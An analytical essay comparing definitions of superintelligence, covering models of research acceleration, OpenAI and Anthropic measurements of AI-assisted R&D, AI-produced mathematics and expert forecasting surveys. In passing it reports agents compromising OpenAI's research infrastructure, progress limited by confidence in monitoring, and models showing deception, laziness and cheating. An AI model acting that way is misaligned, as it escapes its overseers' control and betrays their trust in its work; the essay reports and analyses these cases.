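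The argument starts from parity, the point at which AI contributes as much cognitive work to research as all human researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably reach parity within two decades. In their conservative scenario, power constraints have stopped the largest training runs from growing by then. Each year, algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power for running models doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year and about ten-million-fold over a decade. They calculate that this would bring more than 300 years of technological progress at the old rate. The continuous-time solution gives about 280 years.

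A more pessimistic λ doesn't refute the argument by itself. With λ at 1/3, β has to fall to about 1.07 for the model to reproduce past growth. Making a century of progress in a decade then takes roughly 900,000 times the research effort, which is hundreds of times the earlier estimate, but the conservative scenario still provides a ten-million-fold increase.

The assumption that research effort rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers is more doubtful. If a model can't solve a problem, a million copies of it may do no better than a thousand. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines hardware, spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They point out that if each new capability needs exponentially more compute, this growth would produce only slow, linear gains in ability.

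AI could also speed up its own improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a roughly even chance that AI-driven software research would keep accelerating, based on estimates that doubling research effort has usually more than doubled software efficiency. They also describe how the gains could shrink with each generation. One generation of AI researchers might double the performance of the next, which might then improve its successor by a factor of only 1.5. Their example of a very weak feedback loop is the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959, which presumably helped Xerox's engineers design better photocopiers but didn't cause an explosion in photocopier technology.

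Genewein and colleagues note that a sustained loop could in principle produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the system improves. In finite systems, such growth normally slows long before it becomes extreme, and nobody knows when that would happen in AI research. The conservative scenario doesn't depend on this loop.

### Experiments, institutions and adoption

The model counts only cognitive work, which MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge is too simple, because research also needs equipment, physical work and experiments that must be done in sequence. They try a version in which research input equals cognitive work to the power 0.7 multiplied by physical work and equipment to the power 0.3. If physical work and equipment don't grow, producing the same research input requires an initial jump in cognitive work about 3.7 times larger, and later growth 43% faster. They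 round the total required increase in cognitive work up to ten-thousandfold over the decade, which is still a thousandth of what their conservative scenario provides.

If cognitive work grows ten-million-fold and the number of laboratories doesn't change, this version gives a rate of discovery about 4,700 times higher, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The bottleneck formula, with a cognitive share of 0.7, limits the speedup to 3.3 times. The results differ so much because enough thought can make up for almost any shortage of experiments in this version, but not for any in the bottleneck formula. Neither assumption is believable for science as a whole, but mathematics is probably close to the first and high-energy particle physics to the second.

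MacAskill and Moorhouse report a less optimistic model suggested by the economist Phil Trammell. In this model, AI researchers first take on the tasks that many of them can do in parallel, and eventually there is little left to do but wait for experiments. Progress then rises with the logarithm of effort. Ten million times the effort raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about thirteen times the old rate, without accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. They concede that on these assumptions the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear".

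They nevertheless think it more likely than not. Average progress doesn't depend on the slowest field, so fast progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for a complete lack of progress in particle physics. AI could also spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought on designing the most informative experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. High returns would encourage people to build more laboratories, which robots could later run. AI systems could train for the equivalent of a million years on one subject and combine expertise from many fields.

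The point about experiments is the most persuasive, because scientists often run experiments that a better analysis would have shown to be unnecessary, though nobody knows how many. The point about averages is weaker. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that when a sector becomes much more productive, its share of the economy can shrink, as happened to agriculture. If AI could prove theorems with almost no effort, further theorems might soon add little to what people count as progress. Simulations also require knowing how the simulated system works, which is often what the experiment was meant to find out.

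Institutions are a separate constraint, because their rules can impose waiting periods that a faster AI wouldn't shorten. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key American regulatory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. They suggest that one cause of the delay may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

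Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, make the broader case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them as separate steps, and argue that adoption moves only as fast as people, organisations and laws can change. In one of their examples, factory owners gained little from the electric motor until they redesigned their plants around it, which took decades. Genewein and colleagues see a real possibility of such a future, in which AI has profound effects, but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones.

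MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a fixed delay of a few years would postpone the accelerated decade without cancelling it. This is correct, because a fixed delay makes discoveries arrive later but doesn't lower the rate at which they arrive. But many institutions also have limited capacity. If a regulator can assess 50 drugs a year and laboratories start to submit 500, the regulator still approves at most 50, and the queue grows every year until someone hires more staff or changes the rules.

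How much adoption matters depends on what counts as progress. A theorem or a new particle is a discovery even if nobody uses it, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories affects technology more than science. But laboratories are organisations too, and they would have to reorganise their work to gain much from AI.

### What the AI companies have measured

AI R&D should be one of the easier kinds of research to speed up. Much of the work is programming, the experiments run on computers, and the people who build the AI systems are also the first to use them. OpenAI and Anthropic have published measurements of how much of this work their systems now do.

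In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a definition of capability, and a modest one, because people still choose the tasks. OpenAI used its own measurements to judge that it had met the definition. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

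The company's most widely quoted figure is that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of an agent running, for every human workday in mid-August. Until June, total agent runtime had been lower than total human working time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the figure as more than three days of research output for each human day, but the figure measures running time, not output. An agent can spend eight hours on an approach that fails, or finish a person's full day of work in twenty minutes.

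Even if an agent-workday were worth as much as a human one, OpenAI's research would be less than 4.1 times as fast. With λ at 0.75, 4.1 times the effort gives 2.9 times the rate, and with λ at 1/3 it gives 1.6 times. These values of λ are too uncertain to treat either result as an estimate for OpenAI. OpenAI also expects the overall pace to rise by less than its individual figures.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at researchers' tasks, grouped by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But on tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes involved at least one human intervention. The figures exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may well include much of the most original research. An intervention could be anything from a quick clarification to rescuing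 a failing attempt, so the figure doesn't measure how much human time the agents saved.

Other figures suggest where bottlenecks remain. OpenAI sorted agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output in all six phases grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The company's computing power also grew over that period, so agents may not account for most of the increase. Agents had taken over a good deal of technical support, and one team stopped holding office hours for researchers who needed help.

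Computing power and safety work are both bottlenecks. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and the computing power going to reinforcement learning fell sharply. In August it restricted work on Astra, its newest model, because of Astra's possible cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but researchers moved most of that capacity to other models. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". A more capable AI researcher would not automatically remove that bottleneck, and could make it worse if people found the AI harder to monitor.

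Anthropic measures the share of its AI R&D that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September 2026, it reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, as rated by its own models. It had not found a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress.

The bottleneck formula shows how both findings can be true. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude's share would have to be at least one half. The comparison is rough, because Claude can also help with work it doesn't lead, and the work it leads still takes time. But the share rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. Another year of growth at that rate would take it above one half, and this explanation would no longer account for the lack of a doubling.

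None of these measurements shows how much AI assistance sped up the improvement of AI systems. Runtime and the share of work AI leads measure input, and the number of experiments is at best an intermediate product. To meet the acceleration criterion even within AI R&D, a company would have to show that its models improve several times faster than they would without AI assistance.

### Mathematics as the most favourable case

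Mathematics needs no cells, patients or particle accelerators, so very capable AI should speed it up more than almost any other field. AI systems did produce an extraordinary number of results in the second half of 2026, but checking and understanding them then became a bottleneck.

In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results from an internal version of Astra. OpenAI estimated that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at the prices it charges for another of its models. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote each argument in Lean. OpenAI claimed that nobody had made progress on the main questions for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. The results may still be correct,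 but if people had already made part of the progress, AI brought the results forward by less than OpenAI implied.

In the largest release, on October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, all produced by a model it had not released. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium chatbot.

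Mathematicians write tens of thousands of papers a year, so if the release sped up mathematics considerably, it did so because the problems were unusually important or difficult. OpenAI didn't publish the problems its model failed to solve, so outsiders can't work out which kinds of problem the model is good at. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked the company to publish them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

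OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7, a day after releasing them, because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

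By late November about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but expects some errors, possibly serious, among the results without a Lean proof. Infobae reports that opinions of the writing differ widely. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

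Slow checking limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a mathematician spends ten months finding and writing up a proof, and referees spend another two months checking it. If AI cuts the ten months to almost nothing, the whole process becomes about six times as fast, but it can't get much faster until someone speeds up the checking. For a long proof, refereeing can take years.

Lean removes part of this bottleneck, because a computer can check the logic of a proof far faster than a person can. But someone still has to confirm that the statement in the Lean file is the one mathematicians care about, and that the proof doesn't add an assumption. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to produce its solution to the forced Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 hours to formalise and check it, according to Mint. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed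 that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper, so the paper's argument may not have been checked by a computer. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has the opposite problem, because it has Lean code but no readable paper. Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* reported that Sutherland ran the code on his own computer and knew of at least three other successful checks by professional mathematicians. Alpöge has explained that the method adapts Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved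 Riemann Hypothesis* reported that Claude worked out how long a crucial chain of transformations had to be, and that Alpöge admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had supplied.

Secrecy can also delay checking. On October 26 OpenAI announced three more results and released its model's work on two of them. One is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a problem in geometry, in any number of dimensions. The other disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The third result is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI withheld it so that a committee of five physicists could first decide whether they were convinced. Until the committee releases the proof, other mathematicians can't check it or use its methods.

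Whether this is a bottleneck in discovery depends partly on whether researchers need to understand a result before they can use it. Large parts of number theory already assumed the Riemann hypothesis, so many mathematicians can use the new proof without reading it. OpenAI's October release also included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that this result had removed some technical complications from his own work, as 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reports. In late November the proof was still unchecked, and Kim didn't know whether anyone understood it.

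## Whether meeting one criterion means meeting the other

A model that solves hundreds of open problems in mathematics may still be unable to run a mathematics department. There are two arguments that such a gap would not last. One is that AI that can do the work of organisations would also speed up science, and the other is that AI that speeds up science would go on to acquire the abilities organisations need. Neither argument is a logical proof, since both depend on how the AI develops and how people use it.

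### From organisations to science

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A research laboratory is an organisation.
2. An AI system that meets the organisation criterion can do the work of any organisation.
3. It can therefore do the work of a research laboratory.
4. Its owner can run many copies of it.
5. Many more laboratories would make discoveries several times faster.

Step 2 holds only if the criterion covers every kind of organisation. OpenAI's Level 5 requires a system to do the work of an organisation, so one that ran a taxi company would qualify even if it were no use in a laboratory. Reading "an organisation" as "any organisation" makes the step valid, but it also makes scientific ability part of the definition.

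If an AI replaced the staff of one laboratory and did equally good work, science would advance no faster. Any acceleration would have to come from running copies of the AI, but the owner can copy only the software, not the microscopes, mice or trial patients.

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, compares adding intelligence when something else is scarce to hiring more pilots for an air force that has run out of planes. For any task, he suggests asking how much extra intelligence would help and what would run short once intelligence is plentiful. Experiments on cells and animals can go only as fast as the cells and animals respond. Particle physicists already have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. Laws, habits and the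 limits of physics also restrict what extra intelligence can achieve.

Scarce computing power limits copying even when the research needs no physical experiments. Suppose a laboratory that studies AI uses a fifth of its chips to run its AI researchers and the rest for their experiments. If the researchers became so efficient that they needed no chips at all, the laboratory could run only a quarter more experiments. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that AI R&D and large simulations will take up much of the next decade's new computing power, which would leave less for running models on other work.

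Amodei nevertheless expects powerful AI to speed up biology at least tenfold. Besides analysing data, the AI he has in mind would choose experiments and direct robots or people to carry them out, as a professor directs graduate students. He estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, often a new way of measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of its progress. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than long searches. Many also began as small projects that few people thought promising. CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system, had been known since the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could edit genes.

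These examples probably overstate the role of insight. Scientists who make one great discovery also tend to get more staff and better equipment for the next. The need for experiments also explains part of the 25-year wait for CRISPR. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but an experiment first showed in 2007 that they protect bacteria against viruses. A cleverer biologist might have guessed this sooner but would still have had to test it.

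Amodei is very sceptical that AI could bring 100 years of biological progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. The average rate would be at least as high over the longer period, so his doubt is about the short deadline rather than the rate. If a treatment takes four rounds of experiments and each round lasts a year, even the most intelligent AI could not finish it in one year. Enough laboratories could still work on a thousand such treatments at once. Medicine would then seem almost unchanged for four years, after which many treatments would start to arrive at about the same time.

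The argument is weaker under the replacement version of the organisation criterion, because the copies might be no better than the staff of an average laboratory, while Amodei's case requires talented and creative researchers. The expert-collective version comes much closer to implying acceleration, because a system that met it could do a decade of a field's work in about a year. But science would speed up only if the system's owner used it for research.

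### From science to organisations

The reverse argument goes through AI R&D:

1. AI that speeds up research in general also speeds up AI R&D.
2. Faster AI R&D produces better AI systems.
3. Better AI systems acquire the abilities that organisations need and current systems lack.
4. An AI system will therefore meet the organisation criterion.

Step 1 is likely for an AI that can program, but much less likely for one that only proves theorems. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI was already "substantially accelerating" Anthropic's progress because it wrote much of the company's code. He thought that one generation of AI might build the next autonomously within a year or two. As of September, Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress, though a smaller acceleration could still be substantial. Diminishing returns weaken step 2, but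 slow improvement would be enough because the argument has no deadline.

Step 3 is the most doubtful. The best evidence for it is the long record of AI systems getting better as developers add computing power and training tasks. Amodei says this improvement covers essentially every cognitive skill "we are able to measure". Some of the skills an organisation needs are very hard to measure, so the record may not extend to them.

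A program that checks a proof in one minute could check about five million proofs, one after another, in a decade. A hospital's decision to open a new wing might take five years to judge. A developer could follow thousands of hospitals at once, but in a decade would have only two chances to train a model on the results and try again. The results would also depend partly on luck, since a recession or a rival's closure can affect them regardless of whether the decision was good.

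Developers could instead train a model on records of past decisions. But companies keep most of those records private, and no record shows how a rejected plan would have turned out. Judgement might also develop as a by-product of training on other tasks. *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, The Atlantic's 2023 profile of OpenAI, gives evidence on both sides. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could translate, although nobody had trained it on paired texts in two languages. The company's earlier bots for Dota 2, a team-based video game, beat the best human players, but their intelligence never carried over to other settings.

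GPT-2 learned from a huge variety of web pages, while the bots learned from one game. If faster AI R&D mainly produces systems trained on tasks with quick, clear scores, their abilities may transfer less well than GPT-2's did. But the replacement version only requires an AI to match human managers, who also learn judgement from a small number of cases, and many of whom never become good at it.

An organisation also needs its members to pursue the aims it gives them. Amodei describes training a model as more like growing something than building it, and lists laziness, deception and cheating among the behaviours researchers have seen in models. Faster research might remove these faults, or it might produce more capable systems that still have them.

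Some requirements, such as legal standing, aren't abilities. *machine organizations*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, asks what would prevent machines from being superhuman at legitimacy. AI could become very good at winning people's trust, which is partly a skill, but legitimacy also depends on legal standing.

The argument is therefore fairly strong for organisations whose decisions produce quick results. A taxi company, for example, learns within minutes whether a car reached the customer. AI may take much longer to become able to do the work of a hospital or a pension fund, whose decisions take longer to show results, even if AI R&D goes several times faster.

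### Four combinations

The two criteria allow four combinations, and it is possible to describe a case of each.

| | Multiplies the rate of science | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Can do the work of an organisation** | An AI that runs thousands of laboratories and the factories that supply them | An AI that runs an insurer and discovers nothing |
| **Cannot** | A theorem-proving system that scientists in most fields use, but that can't run a shop | Luna, the AI manager of Andon Market, which depends on human attendants and does no research |

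The AI-run insurer sets premiums, pays claims, answers complaints and adapts when the law changes. It might occasionally make a real discovery, such as noticing in its claims data that a drug causes heart attacks, but a few such findings would not multiply the rate of scientific progress.

An AI that can cope with new laws and angry customers probably has fairly broad abilities, and its owner might be able to use it for research. If so, it fails the acceleration criterion only because its owner uses it for other work. A more specialised insurance system would fail the criterion even if its owner tried to use it for research.

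To meet the scientific criterion, the theorem-proving system has to speed up more than mathematics, which is a small part of science. It could do so if physicists, chemists and engineers could turn enough of their problems into theorems, which is plausible for designing computer chips but hard to imagine for field ecology. The nearest real example is the unreleased OpenAI model that produced 722 mathematical manuscripts. So far there is no evidence that it has sped up science as a whole, and OpenAI hasn't reported how well it would run an organisation such as a shop.

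The insurer is the more realistic of the two mixed cases, because most organisations run by people make few discoveries. But both are coherent, so neither criterion implies the other by definition.

### Three pictures that combine the criteria

Leading AI researchers often describe future systems that seem to meet both criteria. According to The Atlantic's profile, OpenAI's leaders emphasised different criteria in 2023. Altman considered a scientific breakthrough the most important sign of AGI. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, pictured future AI as "an automated organization that does science and engineering and development and manufacturing". Its component AIs would work and communicate at high speed, like bees in a hive. He mused that one such organisation would be as powerful as 50 Apples or Googles.

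Sutskever's automated organisation meets the corporation-sized version of the organisation criterion many times over. It is less clear whether the organisation meets the acceleration criterion, because science is only one of its four activities and he gave no rate of discovery. To triple the world's research effort, it would have to do twice as much research as everyone else combined, which is probably more than fifty companies like Apple do. But it would also manufacture things, so it could build some of the equipment that copies of software alone would lack.

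The bots that played Dota 2 helped Sutskever imagine a superintelligence. He was impressed by how well they worked together and said they seemed to communicate by "telepathy". Their teamwork is good evidence that AI agents can coordinate closely in a game with fixed rules, but weak evidence that a company of such agents could coordinate its engineering and manufacturing.

Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each copy is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and has all the tools of a person who works remotely. It can carry out tasks that take days or weeks, and it asks for clarification when necessary, as a good employee would. Millions of copies run at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The AI has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer.

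A system that met this definition could do the work of most organisations whose staff work at computers, but it wouldn't have to speed up science. Amodei writes that the copies can work together "in the same way humans would collaborate", so his definition doesn't require better teamwork than people manage. In *Organizing Intelligence*'s terms, the country could be supercompetent without being supercooperative. It might then work best as a very large number of small firms, an arrangement better suited to mathematics than to building a particle accelerator.

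A country also doesn't need a common aim, whereas an organisation usually does. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines 50 million geniuses who could be anything from completely obedient to strange and alien in their motives. They could divide their efforts among software, cyber operations, physical technology, relationship building and statecraft. If they put most of their effort into statecraft, they might change the world enormously without speeding up science much.

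Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "a whole research lab in a data center". *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), an MIT Technology Review interview, reports that this goal is the company's "North Star" for the next few years.

Pachocki's picture is the closest of the three to the acceleration criterion, at least for research that needs only computers. It would not fully meet the organisation criterion, even though a laboratory is an organisation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* quotes him as saying that people should still be in charge and set the goals. Choosing what to study is a large part of running a laboratory, so his AI would do the researchers' work but not all of the director's. He expects such data centres eventually to take over the work of entire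 corporations like OpenAI or Google, with only a handful of people left. Whether they would then fully meet the organisation criterion depends on how much those people contributed.

### Which comes first

On OpenAI's scale, invention comes before doing the work of an organisation. One reason is that research can tolerate far more failure. If a model solves a problem in 2% of independent attempts and a checker recognises the correct answer, a hundred attempts will produce a solution about 87% of the time. An organisation often needs every step to work. If an AI gets each step right 98% of the time, it will complete a hundred steps correctly only about 13% of the time.

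A success rate that is useful in research can be too low for doing the work of an organisation. In its October release, OpenAI published about one group of results for every eleven problems it had posed. The release would have been remarkable even if the model had failed at all the other problems, but an insurer that handled only one claim in eleven correctly would soon go out of business.

Research can also benefit from an AI with large gaps in its abilities, because people can do the parts it can't. A mathematician can use a system that produces brilliant ideas but can't plan a week of work. Under the replacement version of the organisation criterion, the AI has to do that planning itself.

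There is also good reason to expect the opposite order, since most organisations need very little invention. *machine organizations* describes how software has gradually taken over the taxi business. Dispatchers used to assign drivers, Uber's software now does this, and Tesla's Robotaxi service has replaced the driver too. People presumably still do other support work there, but replacing them may not require scientific originality.

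Major inventions, unlike running an ordinary shop, may demand more than AI can learn from existing work. The Atlantic's reporter asked Altman whether a model trained only on scientific works from before the 19th century could arrive at Darwin's theory of evolution. Altman believed it could, but said this might require new ideas about how models become creative.

The evidence of 2026 supports OpenAI's order, though only for the weak form of invention that Level 4 describes. AI produced important new mathematics, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index matched freelancers on only about one project in six. Genewein and colleagues' examples of recent AI achievements include proofs, faster algorithms, ideas for new uses of drugs and patches for nearly a thousand Linux security flaws, but no organisation run by AI. They chose the examples to show what might soon become cheap, so the list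 isn't a fair sample, but they could easily have included a successful AI-run company if there had been one.

Poor coordination among AI agents seems to have limited their work in organisations more than their work in mathematics. According to *Organizing Intelligence*, OpenAI's researchers struggled to get agents to cooperate productively even when thousands worked in parallel on open mathematical problems. Agents that work separately can still find proofs. The paper also describes steady or rising demand for experienced managers who can direct complex work across teams, which would be surprising if AI could already do that work well.

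This comparison favours invention, however, because mathematics is the easiest field for AI to speed up and a shop with physical stock is a hard business for it to run. An online business with quick feedback would be a fairer test. The full acceleration criterion, which covers all of science, might still take longer to meet than the replacement version of the organisation criterion.

AI could also meet both criteria at the same time. Genewein and colleagues discuss large collectives of AI agents and recursive self-improvement as separate routes to superintelligence, but expect that several routes may develop in parallel. This is most likely to happen at an AI company, because its main product is research and much of its work takes place on computers.

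*machine organizations* describes a hypothetical OpenAI where AI has replaced the chief executive, researchers and sales staff, but human technicians still maintain the data centres. Using OpenAI's figures for agent runtime, the post calculates that machine labour makes up over three quarters of research time at the company, though a footnote suggests that comparing researchers' salaries with the cost of running the agents may be more informative. Even if that figure is reliable, it covers only the research staff. Pachocki apparently saw a limit within research too, since a March headline in The Decoder said he trusted AI with experiments but not yet with designing complex systems.

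## Which definition serves forecasting

People can learn from a prediction of superintelligence only if they can later agree on whether it came true. Outsiders therefore need to be able to tell when a system meets the definition without relying on the word of the company that built it. Meeting the definition should also have consequences that people can plan for when they have a predicted date.

### How the two criteria score

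The organisation criterion does fairly well on the first two points if it specifies a kind of organisation and a budget. Suppose forecasters have to predict when an AI system will do all the work of a 500-person insurer for no more than those people cost. An auditor could check whether this had happened by reading the accounts and watching what the remaining staff do. The auditor would have to look for hidden contractors, but wouldn't need to know how the AI works. By contrast, the expert-collective version requires a comparison with 2010-era experts, which nobody can run.

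The acceleration criterion is much harder to check from outside. The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed staff and studied internal data, including results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the findings. By October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but this estimate is also very uncertain.

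Even with that access, METR could not rule out that Anthropic's models were improving only slightly faster than before, or three times as fast, which is Altman's lower figure. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the real improvement. The baseline period may also have been unusually slow.

Readers of the report have less evidence than METR did, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster. His reason is serious, and it will probably apply to any company where AI has sped up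 research.

The cause of an acceleration is also hard to establish. The economist Karthik Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause, but not in the computing power used for experiments. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he expects experimental computing power to explain roughly as much of the speedup as AI assistance does. If the two contributed equally to a doubling, AI assistance would account for a factor of only about 1.4, because their effects multiply.

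People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The acceleration criterion is better for forecasting consequences. If science as a whole went ten times as fast, people could expect new medicines, materials and weapons much sooner. However, meeting the criterion would give little warning, because the discoveries would already be arriving. Acceleration within AI R&D would come earlier and could warn of more capable systems, but outsiders depend most on the developer for information about that part of science.

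Employees at other insurers could learn a good deal about their jobs from the date on which AI could replace one insurer's staff, provided that the AI was affordable, but a cancer patient could learn almost nothing from that date. A narrow version of the organisation criterion is better for questions that need a clear answer. Acceleration in AI R&D is more useful for anticipating how fast later AI systems will improve, although it is hard to measure.

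### All tasks and all occupations

Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". In a separate question, respondents estimate when all occupations will be fully automatable. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* kept the questions nearly identical.

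*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results, which cover 2,778 researchers. The next survey collected answers in December 2024, but its results, reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), were not published until September 2026. The table shows the years by which researchers as a group gave each event a 50% chance.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Difference |
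|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

It makes little sense for the occupations date to be later than the tasks date. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the difference is so large, though the definitions and the way they asked the questions may explain part of it. In 2022 AI Impacts gave each participant a random subset of the questions, so many people never had to reconcile the two answers. Some may also have thought of an occupation as more than its tasks, because it includes responsibility and dealing with colleagues.

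The occupations date is also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys it moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, while the tasks date moved only 13 years. Neither date is a good guide to what researchers believe now, since even the newer answers are almost two years old. Only about 10% of those invited responded in 2024, and the survey's authors think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

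Readers can also attach a date to the wrong definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the 69-year difference as an example of how wording affects answers. But it describes HLMI as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is much less demanding than a definition that covers every task. A reader who relied on that description would expect a much weaker machine in 2047 than the respondents had in mind.

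An older survey, from 2012 and 2013, asked experts directly about superintelligence. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports that they expected it to follow high-level machine intelligence within 30 years. The forecast depends on when the 30 years begin. Counting from the latest AI Impacts dates, they would end in 2072 using the date for all tasks, but in 2128 using the date for all occupations.

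People also give different forecasts when asked about discovery than when asked about work. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then. Among staff at Anthropic, which ran the survey, 91% expected AI to be capable of such a discovery and over half expected it to be able to do that much of their job. These answers don't show that people expect AI to meet the acceleration criterion first, because a single discovery is a much easier test than tripling the rate of science.

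In a much smaller poll, Cybernews asked 103 researchers in October 2026 whether various kinds of AI already exist. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought AGI did, 26.2% thought AI capable of recursive self-improvement did, and 5.9% thought ASI did. The last figure represents about six people, so the poll is weak evidence about researchers in general. But it suggests that some of them think an AI well short of superintelligence can be capable of recursive self-improvement.

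### Questions with rules for deciding the answer

A forecasting question also needs a rule for deciding who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly questions a panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

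- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

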